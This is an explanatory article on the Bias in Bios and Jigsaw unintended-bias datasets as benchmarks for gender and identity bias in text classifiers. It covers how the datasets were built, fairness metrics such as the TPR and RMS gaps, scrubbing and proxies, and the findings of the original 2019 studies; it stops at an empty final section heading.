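# Bias in Bios and the Jigsaw Unintended Bias Dataset as Fairness Benchmarks for Text Classifiers

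## What does it mean for a text classifier to be biased?

Bias in Bios and the Jigsaw unintended-bias dataset are two large collections of English text that researchers use to test text classifiers for bias. A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage to a category, such as spam email, a nurse's biography, or an abusive comment. Both collections date from 2019 and, unlike most text collections, include a record of which group of people a text concerns. Researchers can therefore count a classifier's mistakes separately for each group and see whether it makes more of them for some groups than for others.

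*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 short biographies from web pages. Each describes a person in one of 28 occupations, such as professor or rapper, and is labeled female or male based on its pronouns. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the text that follows the first sentence, which names the occupation. Recruiters make similar judgments when they browse candidates' websites, and software may come to do this instead.

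The Jigsaw dataset, also known as Civil Comments, is named after the Google unit that released it and contains about 1.8 million comments from online forums. Paid raters judged each comment for toxicity, defined as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. For about 450,000 comments, raters also recorded which genders, sexual orientations, religions, races or disabilities were mentioned. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, built the dataset to test whether toxicity classifiers rate comments as more toxic for mentioning groups such as Muslims or gay people.

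"Group" means something different in each dataset. In Bias in Bios it refers to the person described, so a female surgeon's biography counts as a woman's. In the Jigsaw dataset it refers to the identity mentioned, whoever the writer is, so a straight woman's remark on same-sex marriage counts as a comment about gay people, but a gay man's complaint about parking does not. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes speaking about someone, speaking to someone and speaking as someone. Both datasets concern speaking about someone, though the biographies blur the line a little because many people write their own in the third person. A classifier that scores African-American English as more offensive than other English is biased against the people who write in it, and the Jigsaw identity labels are not suited to detecting that bias because they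 don't record who wrote a comment.

Every classifier is meant to discriminate in some way. A toxicity classifier, for example, should score insults higher than pleasantries. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses the term "unintended bias" for a difference in performance between groups that the task does not call for. In the paper's example, early toxicity classifiers gave unreasonably high scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". In the training data, a set of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifiers learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

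### Scores, thresholds and errors

A toxicity classifier usually produces a score, often between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold and acts on everything above it. A website that deletes comments scoring over 0.8 will delete fewer harmless comments than one that uses a threshold of 0.5, but it will also leave up more abuse. Because sites choose different thresholds, Borkan and colleagues prefer measures built on AUC, which doesn't require one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Occupation classifiers don't need a threshold either, since they score each of the 28 occupations and predict the one with the highest score.

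A classifier's decision can be wrong in two ways. The invented counts below are for a classifier that decides whether a biography describes a nurse, tested on the biographies of 200 women and 200 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses labelled "nurse" (true positives) | 80 | 16 |
| Nurses missed (false negatives) | 20 | 4 |
| Others labelled "nurse" (false positives) | 20 | 9 |
| Others not labelled "nurse" (true negatives) | 80 | 171 |

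The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of nurses whom the classifier labels "nurse". It is 80% for both women (80 of 100) and men (16 of 20). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people in other occupations whom the classifier labels "nurse". It is 20% for women (20 of 100) and 5% for men (9 of 180). Precision is the share of people labelled "nurse" who are nurses. It is 80% for women (80 of 100) and 64% for men (16 of 25).

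In this example, the false positive rate is higher for women, since a woman who is not a nurse is four times as likely as a man who is not a nurse to be labeled a nurse. But precision is also higher for women, meaning the label is more likely to be correct for a woman, because half the women in the example are nurses and only a tenth of the men are. Which group the classifier treats worse can therefore depend on the rate one picks.

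### Equality of opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two definitions of fair performance on which the creators of both datasets draw. Write Y for the true label (1 for a nurse, 0 for anyone else), Ŷ for the classifier's label and A for the group. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men)

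Equalized odds requires equality of opportunity and also equal false positive rates (the same equation with Y = 0). The nurse classifier in the table satisfies equality of opportunity, because its true positive rate is 80% for each gender, but it fails equalized odds, because its false positive rate is 20% for one gender and 5% for the other.

Hardt and colleagues relaxed the stricter rule with loans and promotions in mind, where the positive label is the one people want and the worry is that deserving people miss out on it. Bias in Bios fits that pattern. Its usual measure is the TPR gap, which is the TPR for women minus the TPR for men in a given occupation. Ignoring false positives also matters less there than the table might suggest, because the classifier must give every biography exactly one occupation. A female surgeon mislabelled as a nurse is a false positive for nurse, but she also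 counts as a missed surgeon and lowers the TPR for women in surgery.

In toxicity classification, the positive label is the undesirable one. A test that compares only true positive rates would miss a classifier's mistake in labeling "I am a gay man" toxic, because the sentence is harmless and the mistake is a false positive. Borkan and colleagues therefore use a definition close to equalized odds.

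Neither definition requires demographic parity, which would mean labeling equal shares of women and men as nurses, and Hardt and colleagues argue against it. A perfect classifier would fail demographic parity on the people in the table, because it would label 50% of the women and 10% of the men as nurses, but it would pass both of their definitions. However, a perfect classifier is only one that agrees with the labels. If raters tend to mark harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a classifier that copies them will look fair. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes a significant assumption, that the labels are reliable.

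### Two kinds of harm

An unequal error rate does not by itself show who is harmed. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses an established distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. For example, an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men does representational harm even if nobody loses a job as a result.

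Bias in Bios is about allocation. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) give the example of a program that filters CVs: if its TPR is higher for men, it overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. The dataset's task is to identify someone's current occupation, which is one step in recruiting but allocates nothing by itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore write of potential allocation harms, which would occur only if an employer relied on such a classifier. Research often overlooks this gap between a classifier's errors and actual harm. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

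Toxicity classifiers can cause both kinds of harm. A site that deletes harmless comments about gay people takes away an opportunity to speak, and a system that treats the word "gay" as an insult also demeans gay people. Failing to detect abuse is harmful too, because it leaves attacks on the same groups online.

The harm a biased classifier causes depends on how people use its scores. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the topic becomes hard to discuss there. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word appear sooner than others. If the moderators publish the whole batch at once, the bias may make no difference to any writer. Dixon and colleagues use "unintended bias" for the model and "unfairness"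 for the effects of using it, and both datasets measure only unintended bias.

### Proxies

Deleting explicit gender words from a biography, an obvious remedy for gender bias, does not fully hide gender from a classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues scrubbed biographies by deleting each person's first name, gendered pronouns such as "she" and "his", and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of women and men from each occupation so that the classifiers could not infer gender from occupation. The classifiers were right 65.5% or 68.2% of the time, depending on their design, compared with 50% for random guessing.

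The remaining clues are proxies, words that still reveal gender after the pronouns are removed. The strongest were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to holding orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes. Hardt and colleagues had already pointed out that ignoring a protected attribute does not work when other features predict it. The law has a related idea, indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a group through a proxy.

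Deleting the proxies as well is impractical because a great many words correlate at least slightly with gender. Some of these words also help identify the occupation. For example, "women" in a physician's biography may refer to the patients, so deleting it would remove information about both occupation and gender.

### Measuring outputs and measuring representations

A modern classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, called an internal representation or embedding, and computes the label from those numbers. Researchers can look for bias in either the representation or the output. Extrinsic measures, such as the TPR gap, compare the model's outputs on a task across groups. Intrinsic measures examine the representations, for instance by checking whether male names lie closer to words about careers than female names do.

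Bias in Bios can be used to measure both intrinsic and extrinsic bias. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) measures intrinsic bias by the average similarity between the embeddings of men's and women's biographies within each profession, and counts higher similarity as less bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures extrinsic bias by the differences in true positive rate (TPR) when language models choose between professions.

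Intrinsic measures need no task and often no labelled test data, so they would be convenient substitutes for measures of bias in applications if the two were correlated. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this across hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They deliberately raised and lowered the bias in word embeddings, then measured the resulting bias in two tasks, detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. In most conditions, they found either no correlation between the two kinds of measure or a negative one.

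*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for large language models given their task in a written prompt. On a pronoun test, gender bias before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in all the models they tried. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the geometry of embeddings with behaviour on a task. Sivakumar and colleagues use "intrinsic" for the model's next-word predictions before prompting, which are already outputs, and apply the same measure before and after. Their finding is good evidence that a model's bias survives prompting, but it gives little reason to trust an embedding score as a substitute for a TPR gap.

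### Where debiasing can act

Debiasing is any change meant to reduce measured bias. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* that a model is called "debiased" once it has undergone such a change, whether or not the change worked. For the two datasets, it helps to distinguish four places where the change can be made.

Methods for reducing bias can change the data, the training or the representations. Scrubbing changes the data, as does the remedy of Dixon and colleagues, who added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the toxic uses of words like "gay". Training can be changed, for example, by giving more weight to errors on a badly served group. Concept erasure alters the representations so that a given kind of classifier can no longer predict gender from them.

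The last place to intervene is the output. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and set a different threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalized odds can also require some randomness in the decisions. The method requires no retraining, but the system must know each person's group when it makes a decision. An employer who removes gender from biographies would therefore have to keep it on file somewhere else to use the method.

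## What is in Bias in Bios, and whom does it leave out?

Bias in Bios consists of online biographies that introduce a person with a name, then "is a", then a job title. The title became the occupation label and the pronouns became the gender label, so nobody had to annotate the texts by hand. This made it easy to build a very large dataset, but it excluded people who had no such biography online.

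### From web pages to labelled biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues took their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages copied from across the web. They searched sixteen of its snapshots, from 2014 to 2018, for lines that begin with two capitalised words (usually a name) followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard list. They allowed extra words before the occupation, so "is a registered nurse" also matched.

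Bias in Bios identified the 28 most common occupations in a small part of the archive. It merged a few titles, for example turning "economics professor" and similar phrases into "professor", and then searched all sixteen snapshots for those occupations.

The last step was to remove duplicates. Two biographies were treated as describing the same person if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict. This rule can merge different people, such as two attorneys called John Smith. It can also miss duplicates. A woman who "is a surgeon" on her hospital's site and "is a professor" on her university's can appear twice, with different labels.

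The search pattern also misses first-person biographies and most biographies of dead people, which say "was a". It excludes anyone who goes by a single stage name, which is presumably more common among rappers and DJs than among dentists.

De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate the task with an invented biography that opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The next sentences say that she graduated from Lehigh University with honours in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The researchers take the label "nurse" from the first sentence, then remove that sentence. The classifier must predict the occupation from the degree and the experience. The scrubbed version also omits the words "She" and "Nancy".

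The label is the title used in the biography's first sentence. If a surgeon is described there as a physician, "physician" is the correct label and a prediction of "surgeon" counts as a mistake.

The 397,340 biographies are short, with a median of 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and a maximum of 194. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% for training classifiers, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 25% for testing. They split each occupation separately, so that even the rare ones make up the same share of all three parts.

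### The 28 occupations

The number of biographies varies greatly by occupation, with 118,400 for professors and only 1,406 for rappers. A classifier that always predicted "professor" would be right for about 30% of the biographies.

The occupations also differ greatly in gender balance. The French Laboratoire Hubert Curien (LabHC) hosts a copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. The lab reports that 46.1% of the biographies are of women. *Fair Enough* (2023), a paper on how to evaluate fairness research, gives the gender balance within each occupation for a sample of 72,578 training biographies. The table combines the two sources for some of the occupations.

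| Occupation | Share of all biographies | Women within the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 1.00% | 94% |
| Nurse | 4.78% | 91% |
| Model | 1.89% | 83% |
| Psychologist | 4.64% | 63% |
| Teacher | 4.09% | 59% |
| Physician | 10.35% | 49% |
| Professor | 29.80% | 44% |
| Attorney | 8.22% | 39% |
| Software engineer | 1.74% | 16% |
| Surgeon | 3.43% | 15% |
| Rapper | 0.35% | 10% |

The sample seems to reflect the whole reasonably well, at least for surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that women were 14.6% of the surgeons in their test set. Although the dataset is large, some of the groups that matter most for measuring bias are tiny. If a tenth of the rappers are women, the test set contains only about 35 female rappers.

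### Several datasets under one name

Bias in Bios has an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. However, Microsoft, where several of the dataset's creators worked, published a program that rebuilds the dataset but did not publish the texts themselves. The program takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. For each person, it produces the full text, the occupation, the gender, the length of the first sentence (so that users can remove it) and a scrubbed copy of the text.

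Researchers who rebuilt the dataset got different numbers of biographies. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, collected 393,423. They say 5,557 of the original 399,000 were no longer on the web, though the original paper reports 397,340. *Fair Enough* used their scraping scripts and got about 396,000. LabHC describes its Hugging Face copy as the version of Ravfogel and colleagues, but it has 2,766 more texts than they reported.

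The Hugging Face copy is the easiest to get because it loads with one line of code. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the copy's 257,478 training texts to reduce gender stereotypes in image generators, a purpose far from the original one.

There are also much smaller versions. LabHC's *Bias_in_Bios_stratify* has 104,000 texts. *medical-bios* has 10,000, all from five medical occupations, and people marked the words that justify the occupation label in 100 of them. The *medical-bios* licence, unlike the original's, rules out commercial use.

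| Version | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 | 397,340 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 255,710 | 39,369 | 98,344 | 393,423 |
| Hugging Face copy | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 | 396,189 |
| *Bias_in_Bios_stratify* | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 104,000 |
| *medical-bios* | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The 1% of biographies missing from the larger copies probably matters little for overall accuracy. A bigger problem is that researchers split the copies anew, so the same biography can be in one team's training set and another team's test set. Anyone who downloads a classifier trained on one copy and tests it on another may be testing it on biographies it was trained on.

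Papers also differ in what they do with the same copy. *InterFair* (2022) started from 393,423 biographies but tested its interactive method on a random sample of 500. With 500 texts, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, compared with a quarter of a point for the full test set. A sample of that size would contain about 17 surgeons, two or three of them women, which is far too few for a TPR gap. (*InterFair* measures bias in another way.)

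Papers also differ in how they scrub the biographies. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng, Mackey and colleagues, 2021) extended the original list of deleted words with "Dr" and "Ph", which are clues more to a person's occupation than to their gender. The Hugging Face copy contains only unscrubbed text, so users have to write their own scrubbing rules. For all these reasons, small differences between scores from different papers mean little. Comparisons are safer when one team ran all the methods on the same copy with the same scrubbing rules.

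### Gender, race and wealth

The gender label has only two values. Microsoft describes it as "binary for simplicity", and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. They consider the label likely to match how people identify, because people usually write their own biographies or have someone who knows them do it. But they say they cannot be sure who wrote the texts. An employer or a publicist may have chosen the pronouns.

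Differences between men's and women's biographies are also hard to interpret when the author is unknown. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite one study in which women on LinkedIn described their accomplishments more modestly than men did, and another in which performance reviews used negative attributes more often for women. If female attorneys' biographies read differently from male attorneys', the cause could be how the women present themselves, how others present them, or what kind of law they practise.

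Cheng and colleagues, who include two of the dataset's creators, tried to add nonbinary people. They repeated the original search for biographies with pronouns such as "they", "xe" and "hir". Because "they" often refers to several people, they read a sample of 2,000 such texts to pick out the ones about an individual. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 of these biographies. It had 21, compared with 10,677 professors' biographies with "she" in the same analysis. The researchers tested whether a classifier favoured nonbinary professors whose biographies resembled women's, and found positive correlations that were not statistically significant. With 21 people, only a very strong effect would have been significant. A larger set would require far more reading by hand, because "they" does not reliably identify biographies of individuals the way "she" and "he" do.

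The dataset has no labels for race or age. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) guessed race from people's names so they could check whether a debiasing method reduced racial as well as gender gaps. For each person, they averaged the probability of being white given the first name and the probability given the last name, then randomly assigned the label "white" with that averaged probability and "non-white" otherwise. They used the labels only for evaluation and warned that such guesses can be inaccurate and reductive. Random labeling errors tend to mix the two groups, so a real racial gap would probably look smaller than it is.

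Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, added an economic status label, because a classifier can be fair on average to women and to people from poorer countries but unfair to women from poorer countries. A program matched places and institutions named in the first sentence of each biography to countries, which the researchers divided into "wealthy" and "other" using World Bank data. The label therefore describes the wealth of a country, not of a person, so a rich surgeon in Lagos counts as "other".

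The researchers checked more than 200 biographies by hand and found that 93% of the labels were right. They used the labels to study nurses and surgeons, and 97.5% of the nurses were labeled as coming from wealthy countries. The 7% error rate is nearly three times the 2.5% of nurses labeled as coming from elsewhere, so much of that smaller group could be mislabeled.

*Fair Enough* applied the same approach to all 28 occupations, which produced a label for about 30% of the biographies. In its sample, only about 84% of nurses are from wealthy countries, and the share is between 82% and 88% for every occupation. It is unclear why the share varies so little between occupations, or why the one for nurses differs so much from the earlier figure. Results for economic status on this dataset deserve more caution than results for gender.

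### Other languages

In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) repeated the collection procedure in Spanish, French and German, using Common Crawl snapshots from the same years. Where a language has masculine and feminine forms of an occupation, they searched for both.

| Language | Biographies | Occupations | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
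| English | 397,907 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 82,863 | 72 | 2.7 |
| French | 59,490 | 27 | 2.5 |
| German | 12,976 | 27 | 3.5 |

The new sets are much smaller, and some of their occupations are very rare. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) reused the Spanish and French biographies but dropped every occupation with fewer than 500 examples, and it left out German.

Scrubbing is also harder in these languages. Zhao and colleagues removed names and some gender indicators, such as pronouns and titles. But French and Spanish also mark gender in many nouns and adjectives, so more clues remain than in English. Gaps measured on scrubbed Spanish and English sets are therefore not quite comparable.

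### How close is this to hiring?

Everyone in Bias in Bios is described on a web page as already having the occupation in question. The dataset contains no applicants, vacancies, interviews or job offers. Recruiters also have to judge graduates, career changers and people out of work, who would not have a biography that begins with the title of the job they want.

The range of jobs is narrow too. The 28 occupations include poets, rappers and composers, whom few employers find by screening CVs, but no drivers, cashiers or cleaners. The web biographies also serve a different purpose from CVs, since they introduce people to clients, patients or readers rather than to a particular employer.

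Bias in Bios does not record employers' decisions, unlike a field experiment that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite as similar in spirit to part of their work. In that experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented CVs, changed only the names, and counted how often employers called back.

De-Arteaga and colleagues address part of this concern, accepting that people with online biographies differ demographically from the workforce and that the dataset does not contain every biography on the internet. They think neither fact is likely to undermine their findings, but they don't argue this further, and the claim is more convincing for some findings than for others.

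It is most convincing for the basic finding that occupation classifiers serve women and men unequally. Zhao and colleagues provide a partial test, because their four sets of biographies have very different gender balances. They used the same multilingual language model to train a classifier on each set, and the average gap in accuracy between women and men in the same occupation ranged from 4 to 9 percentage points. An average of absolute gaps would be above zero by chance alone, especially in a set as small as the German one. Still, unequal performance does not seem to depend on the mix of people in the English data.

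The reply is weaker for the claim that such a classifier would make existing imbalances worse. One of the original classifiers recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. At those rates, a pool of surgeons that was 30% women would produce a shortlist that was about 25% women. This calculation does not require the dataset to match the workforce, but it assumes that the rates would be the same for real applicants, who write different texts for different readers. The dataset cannot test that assumption, so a company that wanted to know its own rates would have to measure them on its own applications.

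## How is gender bias measured on Bias in Bios, and what did the first study find?

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of occupation classifier on the biographies and compared how often each one correctly classified women and men in the same occupation. All three tended to do better on whichever gender was more common in an occupation. Removing first names and pronouns reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

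### The TPR gap and the RMS gap

With Y for the true occupation, Ŷ for the predicted one and A for gender, the TPR gap for an occupation y is:

TPR gap(y) = Pr(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = women) − Pr(Ŷ = y | Y = y, A = men)

A gap of −0.10 for surgeons means that the classifier recognises ten fewer of every hundred female surgeons than of every hundred male surgeons. A positive gap means it recognises women more often.

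De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted the 28 gaps one by one. A single number makes it easier to compare whole classifiers, and Romanov and colleagues, a team that largely overlaps with the first, supplied one in the RMS gap:

RMS gap = √( [gap(1)² + gap(2)² + … + gap(28)²] / 28 )

Here is an invented example with only three occupations.

| | TPR, women | TPR, men | TPR gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
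| Nurse | 0.86 | 0.74 | +0.12 | 0.0144 |
| Teacher | 0.62 | 0.60 | +0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Surgeon | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.16 | 0.0256 |

The plain average of the three gaps is −0.007, which would make the classifier look almost unbiased, because the gaps for nurses and surgeons cancel out. The squared gaps add up to 0.0404. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives an RMS gap of 0.116.

Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, which Romanov and colleagues wanted because they cared more about reducing large biases than small ones. In the example, closing the gap for teachers would lower the RMS gap only to 0.115, while halving the gap for surgeons would lower it to 0.084.

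A simpler measure would be the difference between the classifier's accuracy on all women's biographies and its accuracy on all men's. *MABEL* (2022), a paper on reducing gender bias in language models, reports this difference but adds the RMS gap, because the overall figure ignores how unevenly the biographies are spread over occupations. Professors, by far the largest group, would dominate it. The RMS gap gives every occupation equal weight, so the few rappers count as much as the professors.

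### Three classifiers, with and without gender words

The simplest of the three classifiers represents each biography as a bag of words, which records the words it contains but not their order or frequency. For each occupation, a logistic regression learns a weight for every word, adds up the weights of the words present and converts the total into a probability.

The second classifier replaces each word with an embedding learned from the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. It averages the embeddings in the biography and feeds the average to the same kind of logistic regression. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the classifier can use a word that was rare in its training data.

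The third is a recurrent neural network, which reads the embeddings in order, once forwards and once backwards. It produces a vector h for each word that also reflects the words around it. An attention mechanism then gives the word in position t a score u(t) and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

α(t) = exp(u(t)) / [exp(u(1)) + exp(u(2)) + … + exp(u(T))]

The network represents a biography of T words as the weighted sum of the vectors, α(1)h(1) + … + α(T)h(T), and computes the 28 probabilities from that sum. A word with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept this network fairly simple so that they could inspect the weights.

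They trained each classifier twice, once on the full text and once on text scrubbed of first names, gendered pronouns and titles.

Romanov and colleagues trained a single-layer network on bags of words from the unscrubbed biographies and examined its weights for "surgeon". The words "she" and "her" had large negative weights, and "he" had a positive one. If two biographies differed only in their pronouns, the network would therefore assign "surgeon" a lower probability for the woman's biography than for the man's.

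### The gaps follow the gender balance

For each classifier, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women. A correlation of 1 would mean the 28 occupations lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Classifier | With gender words | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
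| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

These strong correlations mean that the classifiers recognised women more reliably in occupations with many women, such as nursing, and men more reliably in occupations with many men, such as surgery. With only 28 occupations, the differences between the three classifiers are too small to say that one is better than another.

Scrubbing reduced the gender gaps with little effect on accuracy. In the experiments of Romanov and colleagues, it cut the RMS gap from 0.173 to 0.111 and the largest gap for any occupation from 0.511 to 0.385, while the average TPR over all occupations fell only from 0.788 to 0.785. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found roughly unchanged accuracy, and they present scrubbing as a case where fairness improves with little loss of performance. But a gap of 0.385 is still very large. In that occupation, the model correctly classifies people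 of one gender 38.5 percentage points more often than people of the other.

Scrubbing reduced the RMS gap by more than a third but reduced the correlations much less. This is possible because a correlation does not depend on the overall size of the gaps, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) therefore reports both kinds of measure, one for how differently a model treats the genders and one for how closely those differences track the gender balance.

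They also checked whether the pattern holds for a stronger classifier, RoBERTa. This language model was pretrained on a large amount of general text, and they trained it further on the biographies. The correlation was 0.76 with gender words left in and 0.70 after scrubbing, even though their scrubbing also removed words such as "husband" and "wife". Their test set had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so the imbalance was only in the training data. The original finding was therefore not limited to the simple classifiers of 2019.

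### Why unequal recognition compounds an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that a classifier of this kind makes an existing imbalance worse among the people it correctly recognises. Write π for the share of women in an occupation. By Bayes' theorem, the share of women among the members whom the classifier recognises is:

Pr(A = women | Y = y, Ŷ = y) = π × TPR(women) / [π × TPR(women) + (1 − π) × TPR(men)]

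The denominator is the TPR for the whole occupation, which is the average of the women's and men's rates, weighted by the number of women and men. If the women's rate is lower than the men's, it is also lower than this average. The formula then multiplies π by a fraction smaller than 1, so women's share of the recognised members is smaller than their share of the occupation.

The published theorem also requires women to be the minority (π below 0.5). The inequality holds without that condition, but the imbalance compounds only when women are the minority. If a classifier missed more women than men among nurses, most of whom are women, the nurses it recognised would be closer to an even balance.

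The study uses surgeons as an example. For every 1,000 surgeons in the test set, the bag-of-words classifier with gender words would correctly classify about 80 of the 146 women (54.5%) and 606 of the 854 men (71%). Women would then make up 80 of the 686 correctly classified surgeons, or 11.6%, down from 14.6% of all surgeons. Multiplying the original ratio of women to men by 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77, gives the new ratio directly.

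The theorem covers only actual surgeons. A recruiter who searched for everyone labelled "surgeon" would also see physicians and dentists the classifier had mislabelled, and women's share of that longer list could be higher or lower than 11.6%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues took the moral part of their argument from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, whose *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) argues that some policies wrong people by building on an injustice they have already suffered. One of her examples is a 1969 case in which a US court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept African Americans out of a company's better-paid jobs. The arithmetic for surgeons holds whatever caused the shortage of women, but Hellman's argument applies only if past injustice helped cause it. De-Arteaga and colleagues put the same condition on their own claim.

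### Repeated rounds

The fall from 14.6% to 11.6% could grow if classifiers screen people repeatedly. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds of screening with the recurrent network, using the people correctly recognised in one round as the candidates for the next.

They first fitted a straight line to the network's results to predict the TPR gap from the share of women. In each round, they read the gap off this line, used the formula from Bayes' theorem to calculate the new share of women, and carried that share into the next round. The gap alone does not determine the new share, because a gap of −0.2 could come from rates of 0.6 and 0.8 or 0.7 and 0.9, so they plotted a band of possible outcomes for each starting share. In these simulations, the underrepresented gender became rarer over time.

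The published formula for this step has a plus sign where the definition of the gap requires a minus. The plus is probably a misprint, since the formula as printed would make the imbalance shrink.

If the two recognition rates for surgeons never changed, the share of women among surgeons would fall from 14.6% to about 4.4% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten. In the simulation, the gap between the rates widens as women become rarer, which speeds up the decline.

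The simulation adds nobody new to the pool, but real occupations take in new graduates every year, and a surgeon whom one recruiter's software overlooks can still find work through a colleague. Another weakness is that the straight line describes how the gap differs across 28 occupations at one moment, while the simulation uses it to predict how the gap would change within a single occupation over time. The simulation is useful for illustrating how small losses accumulate, but it can't forecast the future of any profession.

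### Swapping the pronouns

A TPR gap does not show which words caused it, so De-Arteaga and colleagues isolated the effect of explicit gender words. They removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender words, so that "she" became "he" and "Mr" became "Ms". The swap changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6%, or more than 4,500 people, with the recurrent network.

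They also looked at which of the bag-of-words classifier's mistakes the swap corrected. Among women, the highest figure was for rappers it had labelled as models (14.7%), followed by pastors labelled as teachers (8.5%). Among men, the highest was for paralegals labelled as attorneys (7.1%).

The percentages are puzzling. The paper defines them as shares of all the corrected mistakes for an occupation, so the figures for female surgeons should add up to 100% over the 27 possible wrong labels, yet the highest is only 4.8%. They may instead be shares of all the women or men in the occupation. If so, the most striking figure, 14.7% for female rappers, may come from five people, since the test set has about 35 female rappers and five out of 34 is 14.7%.

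The swap test measures only what the classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's words. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this is different from testing what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. A man with the same career as a woman might have attended a different college, joined different societies or described his work differently, but the swap leaves those details unchanged.

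Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, showed that a classifier can pass the swap test perfectly and still have a TPR gap for most occupations. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on the biographies and then set its weights for all explicit gender words to zero, so swapping those words could no longer change any prediction.

The two measures can give opposite results about which gender is at a disadvantage. In the same classifier with its original weights, female words counted against "architect", "filmmaker" and "pastor", but the classifier still recognised women in these occupations more often than men. Other words in the women's biographies must have more than offset this effect. Chen and colleagues also tested two pre-trained language models, BERT and ALBERT, and found that the effect of the swap was smaller than the TPR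 gap for nearly all occupations, and in a few cases was in the opposite direction. A low score on the swap test is therefore weak evidence of a small TPR gap.

The original test also doesn't measure the effect of first names, since it deleted them. An, Baumler and colleagues (*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, 2025) inserted different first names into the same biographies and asked four large language models for the occupation. In occupations dominated by one gender, the TPR was higher when the name matched that gender. Names alone can thus produce the pattern found in the 2019 study.

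### What remains after scrubbing

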